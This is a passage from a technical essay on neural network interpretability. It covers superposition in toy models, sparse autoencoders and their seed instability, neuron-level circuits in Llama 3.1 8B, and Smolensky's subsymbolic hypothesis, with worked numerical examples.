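Here *x* is the list of feature values, *h* the activation vector of the small layer and *x*′ the attempted copy. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The bias *b* is a number added to each output, so a negative bias works like a threshold. Column *i* of the matrix *W*, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature *i*. The network reads the feature by measuring how far the activation vector extends along the same direction, and the output for feature *i* is

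$$x'_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(W_i\cdot W_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big)$$

The sum in the middle is the interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, which is possible for at most *m* features. Training minimizes the loss

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

in which $I_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. An error on an important feature costs more.

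Without the ReLU, a network with *m* dimensions gains nothing by representing more than *m* features, so it represents the *m* most important ones and ignores the rest. Elhage and colleagues found the same result with the ReLU when the features were not sparse. When they made the features sparser, the network began to represent more than *m* of them. In networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features started to share dimensions first, while the most important ones kept a dimension each. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

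The simplest way to share is to put two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one axis. If A has the value 0.8 and B is absent, the value on the axis is 0.8. The output for A is 0.8, and the output for B would be −0.8, but the ReLU turns it into 0, so both outputs are correct. The arrangement fails only if both features are present, because they cancel. If both have the value 1, the value on the axis is 0 and so are both outputs.

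Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often this happens. Let each feature be present with probability *q* = 1 − *S*, and let A have importance 1 and B importance *I*. If the network gives the axis to A alone, the best it can do for B is to output B's average value. If the features share the axis, each has an error equal to the smaller of the two values whenever both are present. The expected losses are

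$$L_{\text{A alone}}=I\left(\frac{q}{3}-\frac{q^2}{4}\right), \qquad L_{\text{shared}}=(1+I)\,\frac{q^2}{6}$$

As features get rarer, the loss from ignoring B falls roughly in proportion to *q*, but the loss from interference falls with *q*², because interference happens only when both features are present. So sharing always gives a lower loss if the features are sparse enough. If A and B are equally important, each must be present less than 57% of the time. If B has a tenth of A's importance, each must be present less than 16% of the time.

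When *q* passes such a value, the better of the two arrangements switches abruptly, although both losses change smoothly. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with the freezing of water. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, and found fairly sharp borders between ignoring a feature, sharing a dimension and dedicating one. Other researchers replicated these results in comments published with the paper. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, without the bias, and found a further arrangement in which both features point the same way. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that the borders look quite different with another activation function instead of the ReLU. The general pattern therefore seems reliable, but the exact positions of the borders may not hold for other networks.

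### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important, very sparse features in two dimensions, the trained networks arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, an active feature adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and cos 144° = −0.81 to each of the other two readings.

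When a feature A is absent and one of its neighbours is present with the value 1, the reading for A is 0.31 instead of 0. A bias of −0.31 removes this error. If both neighbours are present, they add 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the bias, so A appears to be present at almost a third of full strength. A larger negative bias would remove this error too, but it would also suppress more of the true readings.

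Even the smaller bias lowers the true readings. When A alone is present with the value 1, the network now reads 0.69. Making all five directions about 20% longer can correct this, but it also raises the interference, so the bias has to become −0.45. The network then reads A as 1 when its value is 1, but as only about 0.28 when its value is 0.5. Elhage and colleagues found that training produced longer directions and a slight negative bias, which lets through some interference from one neighbour but keeps the true readings more accurate.

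The network makes a different error if A is present together with a feature two places away. A's own contribution of 1 and the interference of −0.81 add up to 0.19, and the original bias of −0.31 brings the total below zero, so the network misses A.

These errors matter less when features are sparser. If each feature is present 30% of the time, both neighbours of A are present together 9% of the time, but if each is present 5% of the time, this falls to 0.25%. Elhage and colleagues used the 5% frequency in an experiment where they varied the frequency of only one feature. When that feature became more common, the other four directions moved away from its direction. When its frequency fell to about 40% of the others', the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

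Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets in larger networks. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and a feature in a pentagon gets 2/5. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered around such values, as if the network had divided its space into small separate figures. This may limit interference, since features in separate figures are at right angles and don't interfere with each other. But they suspected that such neat geometry was partly peculiar to their model.

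### The same bargain on different terms

The core of the argument has not changed since 1986. Hinton and colleagues observed that localist units are inactive most of the time and proposed using them more often. Elhage and colleagues made nearly the same observation when they wrote that superposition exploits a gap between how sparse the neurons are and how sparse the features are. In both cases, items that share units interfere with one another, and the remedy is to filter out weak signals. A semantic unit in the word model stays off unless its support is unanimous, and in the pentagon a negative bias removes small readings.

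The older argument covered unrelated items as well as related ones. Coarse coding depends on neighbours that need similar responses, but the word model handles unrelated meanings. The word model has only one word present at a time, whereas in the toy model any features can occur together and the network must recover the strength of each. This is why the probability that features co-occur became central in 2022.

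Similarity also affects how the toy model arranges features. Elhage and colleagues tried features that always occur together, as fur and ears might in pictures of animals. The networks tended to put such features at right angles when there was room, side by side when there was less, and merged into a single direction when there was less still. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. By contrast, coarse coding gives nearby positions of a dot similar patterns, even though the dot is never in two positions at once, because similar responses to nearby positions are useful. The toy model only has to copy its inputs, so generalizing from one feature to another doesn't help.

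A clearer difference is that these arrangements came from training. The 1986 calculations assume random zones and random sets of words, with one unit per item as the comparison. In 2022 the same training procedure produced either kind of code, depending on the data. Elhage and colleagues showed this most directly with a network computing the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units. When features were present 30% of the time or more, each unit served a single feature. At 1%, some units served one feature and others several. At 0.1%, every unit served many. A localist who expects common, important things to have their own units could cite the first result, and an advocate of distributed codes could cite the last.

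The link to compressed sensing was also new to the argument. This is a branch of mathematics about recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most of the numbers are zero. If at most *k* of *n* numbers are nonzero, recovery requires a number of dimensions *m* that grows at least as fast as $k\log(n/k)$. When *k* stays fixed, *n* can grow exponentially with *m*. This agrees with the earlier count of $2^m$ patterns for items that occur one at a time. In the toy model *k* doesn't stay fixed, because each feature is present with probability *q*, so adding features also adds to the number present at once. Replacing *k* with *qn* gives

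$$m\ \ge\ c\,n\,q\log\frac{1}{q}$$

for some constant *c*. For a given sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The constant isn't known, but one can still compare cases. Features that are present 1% of the time allow about five times as many per dimension as features that are present 10% of the time, and at 0.1% the factor is about 33. This is an upper limit. Compressed sensing can use elaborate recovery procedures, while the toy network has only a single weighted sum for each feature, followed by a ReLU.

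All of these comparisons count units or dimensions. Superposition may be less attractive if computing time is the scarce resource. Elhage and colleagues discussed mixture-of-experts models, in which a network has many blocks of units and runs only a few of them on any input. Such a model can dedicate units to rare features without running those units on every input. Elhage and colleagues' preliminary calculations suggested that, in the ideal case where idle units use no computation, dedicated units would be at least as good as shared ones. Hinton and colleagues had framed their argument around the hardware of the brain, in which idle units still take up space. Whether localist codes are wasteful therefore depends on whether the goal is to save units or computation.

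### Evidence from trained language models

Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalize from their small networks. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for a measurable effect of superposition on how the loss, a measure of prediction error, falls as real language models get wider.

They began with a version of the toy model in which some features are much more frequent than others, and changed the training procedure so that they could turn superposition up or down. Training often includes weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. With enough decay, the network represented only the most frequent features. When they reversed the decay, so that training pushed each feature's vector towards length 1, the network represented nearly all features, in overlapping directions. At the same width, networks with more superposition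 had a lower loss.

How the loss fell with width also depended on whether the network ignored rare features or represented them all. If it ignores rare features, its loss is proportional to their total frequency. If the *i*th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with *α* greater than 1, the loss falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$, where *m* is the width. With *α* = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by only about 13%. If the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference. In the toy model, an error grows with the square of the overlap between two directions, and when many directions share *m* dimensions as evenly as possible, the squared overlap is about 1/*m*. Doubling the width then halves the loss almost regardless of the frequencies, though the loss falls faster when they are very uneven, with *α* above about 1.5.

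The overlaps get small in wide layers. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. If 100 other features are fully active and their effects have random signs, the total interference is typically about 0.16, half of what a single neighbour contributes in the pentagon.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of openly available language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. The models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, but most have layers of at most a few thousand dimensions. A model scores each token with a weighted sum of its final layer, and the weights give the token a direction. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues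 found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $1/m^{0.91}$, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Token frequencies follow a power law with *α* close to 1, so a model that ignored rare tokens should have improved much more slowly.

This is the most direct comparison here between the capacity argument and real models, but it is weaker evidence than the match in exponents suggests. A language model has to represent much of its vocabulary, and with more tokens than dimensions, the token directions cannot all be at right angles. Some superposition of tokens was therefore almost guaranteed, and it doesn't show that abstract features in the middle layers, such as a text being in French, are also in superposition. The result for overlaps is weak evidence too, because directions chosen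 at random also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*.

The fall in loss is more informative, but wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that their toy model leaves out the layers that process the text, and that they could not separate the contributions of width and depth. They argued that these should be similar in well-proportioned models, in which case the exponent would still be near 1. They also cited an earlier model in which the loss falls as 1/*m* because many units do the same job and their errors average out. They thought that model applied mainly to networks with excess capacity. That is probably right, but an exponent near 1 still isn't proof of superposition, because averaging can also produce it.

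If superposition makes models better for their size, developers have a reason to encourage it. Liu and colleagues suggested doing so to get the performance of a larger model from a smaller one. Elhage and colleagues saw superposition mainly as an obstacle to understanding a model. They could remove it from the toy networks by penalizing activity in the small layer, but this increased the loss.

Superposition also makes the connections between features harder to understand. In the pentagon, the matrix $W^{T}W$ links each feature to its neighbours with a weight of 0.31, although nothing in the data connects them. A researcher would be mistaken to read that weight as part of the network's method. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, again using small artificial networks. They had come to regard it as a central difficulty in explaining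 how a model works in general, and not just why it gave a particular answer.

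## Units or directions as the coordinates of a network

In the toy model of 2022, one could turn the whole pentagon by any angle without changing a single output. The outputs depend only on the biases and on the lengths and overlaps of the directions, which the matrix $W^TW$ lists, and these stay the same if all the directions turn together. If $R$ is the matrix that performs the turn, then

$$(RW)^T(RW)=W^TR^TRW=W^TW$$

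Only the five directions in that small layer have a meaning, so it makes no sense to ask what its first unit stands for. In other layers the units do matter, and researchers have to decide whether to describe a network unit by unit or pattern by pattern. "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", Smolensky's chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), discusses this choice. A neural interpretation describes units, while a conceptual one describes whatever stands for concepts, which in a distributed code means patterns. The two are the same description in different coordinates only in some networks.

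### Two units without a nonlinearity

Suppose a layer of two units, with activities $a_1$ and $a_2$, feeds another layer of two units:

$$b_1=1.5a_1+0.5a_2, \qquad b_2=0.5a_1+1.5a_2$$

The network has no threshold or ReLU, so it is linear. If we describe it unit by unit, it has four connections, and each unit affects both units in the next layer. But it turns the pattern (1, 1) into (2, 2) and leaves the pattern (1, −1) unchanged. Every activation vector is a weighted sum of these two patterns, so the network doubles what the units have in common and keeps the difference between them the same.

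To describe the network this way, we turn the axes by 45 degrees and use the coordinates

$$u=\frac{a_1+a_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v=\frac{a_1-a_2}{\sqrt2}$$

where dividing by √2 keeps all lengths the same. The network then turns *u* into 2*u* and leaves *v* as it is. For the input (3, 1), the unit description gives $b_1=4.5+0.5=5$ and $b_2=1.5+1.5=3$. The pattern description starts with $u=4/\sqrt2$ and $v=2/\sqrt2$ and doubles the first to $8/\sqrt2$. Converting back gives (5, 3) again. The same works for any linear network, because if $b=Ma$ in one set of axes, then $b'=(RMR^T)a'$ in the turned axes. No test of inputs and outputs could show that one description is right and the other wrong.

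One description can still be more convenient than the other. This network has two connections when described in patterns and four when described in units. A network that multiplied one unit by 2 and the other by 1 would have two connections between units and four between patterns. Damage also looks different in the two descriptions. If the first unit fails, the pattern (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), which is half of (1, 1) minus half of (1, −1). This changes both numbers in the pattern description but only one in the unit description, where it goes to zero. Someone who studies brain injuries might therefore prefer units even if the brain were linear.

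Adding more linear layers doesn't change any of this. Several linear layers in a row compute nothing that a single one couldn't, so they can't solve the "exclusive or" problem. A network needs a nonlinear step to do that.

### What a ReLU changes

A ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so its effect depends on the coordinates used to describe the activation vector. If the ReLU acts on the units, the vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If it acts on coordinates along axes turned 45 degrees counterclockwise, the same vector becomes (0, 0), and if the axes are turned 45 degrees clockwise, the vector doesn't change.

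| Axes the ReLU acts on | Coordinates before | Coordinates after | Result in terms of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two units | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Turned 45° clockwise | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Turned 45° anticlockwise | (0, −√2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The same rule removes half the pattern in one network, all of it in another and none of it in a third. Relabelling the axes cannot turn one of these networks into another.

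One can still describe the first network in terms of patterns, provided one works out what its ReLU does to them. In the coordinates *u* and *v*, the new values are

$$u'=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)+\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)}{2}, \qquad v'=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)}{2}$$

This description is exact, but the nonlinearity means that the patterns no longer follow separate rules. Each unit's new value depends only on its own old value, whereas each pattern's new strength depends on both old strengths. For example, the vector (1, −1) starts as a pure difference, with $u=0$ and $v=\sqrt2$, and ends with equal amounts of both patterns, $u'=v'=0.71$. The nonlinearity has turned part of the difference into common activity.

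This only happens for some inputs. If both units are positive, the ReLU changes nothing and the layer is linear. More generally, a ReLU network is linear across inputs that turn on the same units. A researcher who explains one answer at a time can therefore use patterns much more freely than one who wants rules that hold for every input.

Interpretability researchers say that a layer like this has a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the definition from a 2021 paper by Elhage and others. A basis, or set of axes, is privileged if the network applies operations that depend on those axes and so encourage features to line up with them. Features may still not line up with the axes after training. The small networks that computed absolute values had a ReLU on every hidden unit, but very rare features still shared units.

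### Neurons in a language model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps an activation vector for each token of the text, called the residual stream, and each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to it. The attention block adds information from other tokens. The feedforward block, usually called an MLP, works on each token separately. It maps the residual stream to a wider layer of units, applies a nonlinearity, and maps the result back with a second set of weights. Researchers usually call the units of this wider layer the transformer's neurons. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream and 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total.

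The neurons form a privileged basis, because the nonlinearity acts on them individually. The residual stream largely lacks one. The blocks read from it and write to it through matrices of weights, so one could turn the whole stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. There is also a normalization step, but it divides the vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length, which turning doesn't change. (Llama also rescales each coordinate by a learned amount, but the next matrix can absorb this.)

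A neuron is also more than a coordinate. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and the output of the whole block is a sum of such vectors:

$$m=\sum_i h_i d_i$$

where $h_i$ is the activity of neuron *i* and $d_i$ is the vector it writes. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 of these vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot all be at right angles. The same neuron is thus an axis in one space and a direction in the next. If a researcher says that a model represents French by a direction in the residual stream, this doesn't rule out that a single neuron writes it.

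### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and most aren't aligned with units, researchers need a way to find them. Since 2023 the most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

Its first part, the encoder, takes an activation vector *x* and calculates how strongly each entry in the list is present:

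$$f=g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

It subtracts a fixed vector $b_{\text{pre}}$, takes one weighted sum for each entry, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function *g*, traditionally a ReLU. The entries are called latents, and *f* holds their strengths. A negative bias again acts as a threshold.

The second part, the decoder, has a direction $d_i$ for each latent and tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

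$$\hat{x}=b_{\text{pre}}+\sum_i f_i d_i$$

In a common version, training adjusts all the weights to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

while holding the directions at length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every bit of latent activity at a price λ that the researcher chooses. Without it, the autoencoder could use hundreds of latents for every vector and the result would be no easier to read than the units. A variant called TopK replaces the penalty with a limit. It keeps only the *k* strongest latents and sets the others to zero. After training, a researcher looks at the texts that activate a latent most strongly and tries to say what they have in common.

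A small example has two units, three latents and no biases. The directions are 120 degrees apart: $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(-0.5,0.87)$ and $d_3=(-0.5,-0.87)$. Suppose the encoder measures how far the activation vector extends along each direction. If only the second feature is present, with strength 0.8, the vector is (−0.4, 0.69) and the encoder's three sums are −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly from the remaining latent. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The correct two latents are active, but at half strength, so the decoder rebuilds the vector at half its length. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this, but a feature that occurred alone would then be rebuilt at twice its true strength.

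The three directions in the example give each vector many possible sets of strengths, whereas a change of axes in two dimensions would give it exactly one pair of coordinates. The directions add up to zero, so we can add the same amount to all three strengths without changing the vector. For example, the strengths (0, 0.8, 0), (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 1.8, 1) all give (−0.4, 0.69). The sparsity penalty is lowest for the first set, whose strengths total 0.8, compared with 1.1 and 3.8 for the others.

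The activation vector alone doesn't determine its description in latents. The researcher has to assume that the network uses few features at a time, and the sparsity penalty imposes this assumption. If the assumption is correct and the features are sparse enough, the method has a good chance of finding them, for reasons known from compressed sensing. But the penalty would also produce a sparse description of a network that used many features at a time.

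The penalty also tends to merge features. Suppose a model has a direction of length 1 for French and another, at right angles, for legal text. For a French contract, an autoencoder with these two latents uses both at strength 1 and is penalized on a total strength of 2. If it has room for a third latent halfway between them, it can rebuild the same vector with that latent alone, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Under a TopK limit, it would use one of its *k* places instead of two. A longer list of latents may therefore include one for French legal text even if the model only combines separate directions for French and legal text.

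### Different runs, different lists

If sparse autoencoders found the features that a network really uses, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on one feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds.

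Paulo and Belrose found the same kind of disagreement across several layers of three language models, two datasets and several autoencoder designs. ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity, although Paulo and Belrose describe TopK as the state of the art. So an autoencoder that does better at its training task does not necessarily find a more reproducible list of latents. They concluded that researchers should treat the latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, and not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

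Changing the size of the list causes further problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define "canonical" units as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find such units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes, using a method they call stitching, and concluded that the lists are incomplete.

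To test whether latents can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions that the first had learned, treating each direction as if it were an activation vector. In the example above, the meta-SAE might split the direction for French legal text into one for French and one for legal text. They found that latents often did decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder, as we would expect if the sparsity penalty merges features. But the directions alone don't prove that the model itself works with the smaller parts, because it could have a separate mechanism for French legal text whose direction happens to lie between the other two.

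Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give reasons to think that the latents are less arbitrary than 70% disagreement suggests. They estimated the probability that a latent similar to each one would appear in another training run, across many seeds, models, layers, list sizes and designs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activation vectors and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

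The unstable latents also lay in parts of the space that did reappear from one run to the next. For example, suppose some activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle, and an autoencoder has eight latents to cover it. Placing them 45 degrees apart works well, but the first can go anywhere on the circle, so two runs might find the same plane and have no direction in common. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that seed dependence often comes from this kind of ambiguity rather than pure noise. They also built more stable autoencoders, without losing accuracy, by pooling distinct features from several runs.

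This makes Paulo and Belrose's result look less damaging, but it doesn't remove the problem. If eight latents share a plane, removing one may do little harm because the others can compensate. Removing them all together could still have a large effect. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports hidden redundancy among latents and finds that some are polysemantic.

### Circuits made of neurons

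Researchers mostly turned to learned directions because they believed that individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues cite Smolensky (1986) for the idea that a network's concepts need not line up with its neurons, but they argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

They compared the two descriptions by looking for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for its behaviour on some task. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to choose the parts of the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

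To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activity and measured *m*, the difference between the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the two verbs. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part set to its average. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse and averaged only the circuit. If the circuit is complete, the preference should then disappear.

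Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the feedforward blocks as the neuron basis. Arora and colleagues used the activities of the neurons themselves, before the second set of weights, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this is because the neurons form a privileged basis and the outputs don't. That makes sense, since a single neuron can change all 4,096 coordinates of the output, so a circuit made of output coordinates may need many of them to capture one neuron's effect.

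Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of latents until the method for choosing the parts also changed, from integrated gradients to RelP. Integrated gradients estimates a part's influence by averaging over several steps between the two sentences. RelP treats the model as linear by holding its nonlinear operations fixed at their values for the given sentence. It then calculates a part's influence by multiplying the part's change in activity by the sensitivity of the verb score to that part.

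Even in a linear model, the choice of axes affects how compact a circuit is. Suppose the activity of two units changes by (2, 0) and the output's sensitivities to them are (1, 0). The first unit contributes 2 to the change in output and the second contributes nothing. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the changes become (√2, √2) and the sensitivities (1/√2, 1/√2), so each coordinate contributes 1. The total is still 2, but the circuit now needs two parts instead of one.

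With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is about the same as the number of latents needed. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two parts, so it is a very small share of the model. RelP approximates the model, but the circuits were tested on the original model, so the approximation can't have inflated the scores. Results from two of Google's Gemma 2 models gave further support.

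The autoencoders came from an existing collection, trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and feedforward blocks, not on the neurons' activities, so the comparison is not strictly between two sets of axes for the same space. A circuit's size is also only an upper bound on the number of parts needed, and a better selection method might find smaller circuits in either description. On the other hand, the test favored the autoencoders in one respect, because their circuits could include an error term, which neuron circuits don't have. This term contains whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and nobody can interpret it.

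Sparse circuits are compatible with superposition, so the result doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. If 100 neurons serve 1,000 features, with five neurons for each feature, then each neuron takes part in 50 features. A task that depends on a few features will still have a small circuit, even though every neuron is polysemantic. Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated feedforward blocks in newer models may have allowed more features to fit in without making the activity less sparse.

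They also looked at whether the neurons in a circuit are interpretable. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 neurons with a strong influence on the answer and picked out 23 whose descriptions, written by another model, were especially meaningful. These neurons formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that researchers at Anthropic had found with learned features in a different model. When they weakened the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

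This is good evidence that some neurons have a readable role, but weaker evidence that the whole circuit does, because the 23 neurons were chosen partly for having clear descriptions. The groups also match their names only loosely. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. Neither is specific to Dallas, though together they may narrow down the place, as overlapping zones do in coarse coding. Changing a group's strength meant multiplying the activities of all its neurons by the same number, which moves the activation vector along a direction. So although the description starts with neurons, its meaningful parts are mostly patterns across small groups of them.

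The connections are harder to simplify than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach faithfulness above 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group them.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead describes transformers trained with nearly all their weights at zero, so that each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Part of the motivation is that a circuit made of learned features may reflect the researcher's choice of features as well as the model's own mechanism. Sparse weights also give the stream preferred axes, because rotating the axes would make many of the zero weights nonzero, just as rotating the axes of the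 two-unit network can turn two connections into four. In simple hand-made tasks, the circuits often contained neurons and residual coordinates that matched natural concepts, with few connections between them. But making the weights sparser also made the models less capable.

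## Smolensky's subsymbolic paradigm

The circuits of neurons that Arora and colleagues traced still had a great many connections. Better methods may yield shorter descriptions, but it may also be impossible to describe a network exactly in terms of concepts such as "Texas" or "plural". In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Paul Smolensky (1988) proposed a similar hypothesis about the human mind, which he took networks to model. He said he was formulating the hypothesis, not defending it. The journal published his article with commentaries by other researchers and his response.

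### Three hypotheses and a rejected one

A beginner in physics solves a problem by following memorized rules one at a time, while an expert often sees the answer without consciously applying any rule. Smolensky attributes skilled performance of this sort, including fluent speech and perception, to what he calls the intuitive processor. Most cognitive scientists had assumed that it follows rules too, only unconsciously, and that the rules operate on symbols with roughly the meanings of words. He calls their approach the symbolic paradigm. His alternative, the subsymbolic paradigm, combines three hypotheses:

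- (8a) The intuitive processor is a dynamical system. Its state is a vector with one number for each unit, and a differential equation determines how the state changes. The connection strengths are the parameters of that equation, and they hold the system's knowledge.
- (8b) Whatever stands for a consciously used concept is a complex pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns.
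- (8c) In general, a description that is complete, formal and precise is tractable only at the level of the units, and not at the level of concepts.

He rejects hypothesis 9, that each unit means roughly what a word means.

For 8a, Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, gives a common form of the equation:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=f(Ws+\iota)-s$$

Here *s* is the activation vector, *W* the weight matrix, *ι* the external input and *f* a function that is usually nonlinear. The activities stop changing when $s=f(Ws+\iota)$. A transformer fits 8a only loosely. Its state is a list of numbers, but that state passes through a fixed series of layers with different weights instead of settling over time according to one equation.

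The units in 8b are subconceptual, meaning they stand for something finer than the concepts people use in the task. In a well-known model of the English past tense, "go" is a pattern over features that few speakers have ever thought about, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

Smolensky rejected hypothesis 9 because hypothesis 8a lets each unit do nothing more than combine numbers. A symbolic program gets its power from complicated operations on symbols with simple meanings. Since a unit's operations are simple, he concluded that its meaning has to be more complicated. He thought networks with one unit per word might explain how quickly people name words, but he asserted without proof that they couldn't answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical. He also noted that Feldman's group in Rochester accepted hypothesis 9 and usually gave its units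 more powerful operations, which often resembled a few lines of computer code.

### Approximation instead of implementation

A suitable network could simulate a digital computer, so a critic could accept 8a and 8b and still hold that the network in the brain merely runs a symbolic program. Smolensky relied on 8c to exclude this. If a computer implements Lisp correctly, a Lisp program describes exactly what the computer does at that level, and the programmer can ignore the circuits. If some symbolic program described intuition just as exactly, 8c would be false. Smolensky granted that connectionism would then become "mere implementation", which he called a "genuine defeat".

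When an ordinary computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activities and weights, not the concepts of the task, so the simulation is not a counterexample to Smolensky's account.

Smolensky compared the subsymbolic and symbolic levels to quantum and Newtonian mechanics. Physicists can derive from quantum mechanics that Newton's laws hold approximately for large, slow bodies. They still use Newton's laws to explain the path of a ball, although no ball obeys them exactly. In his response to the commentaries, Smolensky called this relation refinement, to distinguish it from implementation.

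A network he built with Mary Riley illustrates his view. It answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance goes up. One group of units represents the changes in current, voltage and resistance, and another group contains a unit for each combination of changes that physics allows. No unit represents Ohm's law. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always reaches the answer that the law requires. If time is short or the question contains a contradiction, it satisfies as many of its constraints as it can, and it may violate the law. Ohm's law is therefore an exact description of the network only under ideal conditions.

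The well-known model of rooms has 40 units, which stand for features such as a ceiling or an oven. When the units for ceiling and oven are turned on, the unit for a coffee pot also becomes active, but the unit for a computer does not. One of the network's stable states represents a typical kitchen, and nearby states lead to it, though no single unit stands for a kitchen. Smolensky thought it was useful to say that the network has a concept of a kitchen, but that this description was too informal to be the basis of an exact model.

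He listed several limits in which symbolic descriptions become exact. One is unlimited time, as in the circuit network. Another is that the overlap between stored vectors goes to zero, which removes interference between them. This limit bears directly on superposition. If *k* other features are fully active in a layer of *m* dimensions, with typical overlaps and random signs, they disturb the reading of a feature by about

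$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

Reducing the disturbance to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many dimensions. In a layer with superposition, a statement such as "the vector contains French at strength 1" is only approximately true of the reading, and it gets more accurate as the layer gets wider. But a threshold can remove small disturbances entirely. So although superposition gives a reason to expect imprecision at the conceptual level, that imprecision may not reach the network's answers.

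Hypothesis 8c has an exception. Smolensky pointed out that in a purely linear network, patterns obey laws of exactly the same kind as units do. The network of two linear units that doubled one pattern and preserved another was an example. The hypothesis therefore depends on the nonlinear steps and on how much they mix the patterns that stand for concepts.

### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

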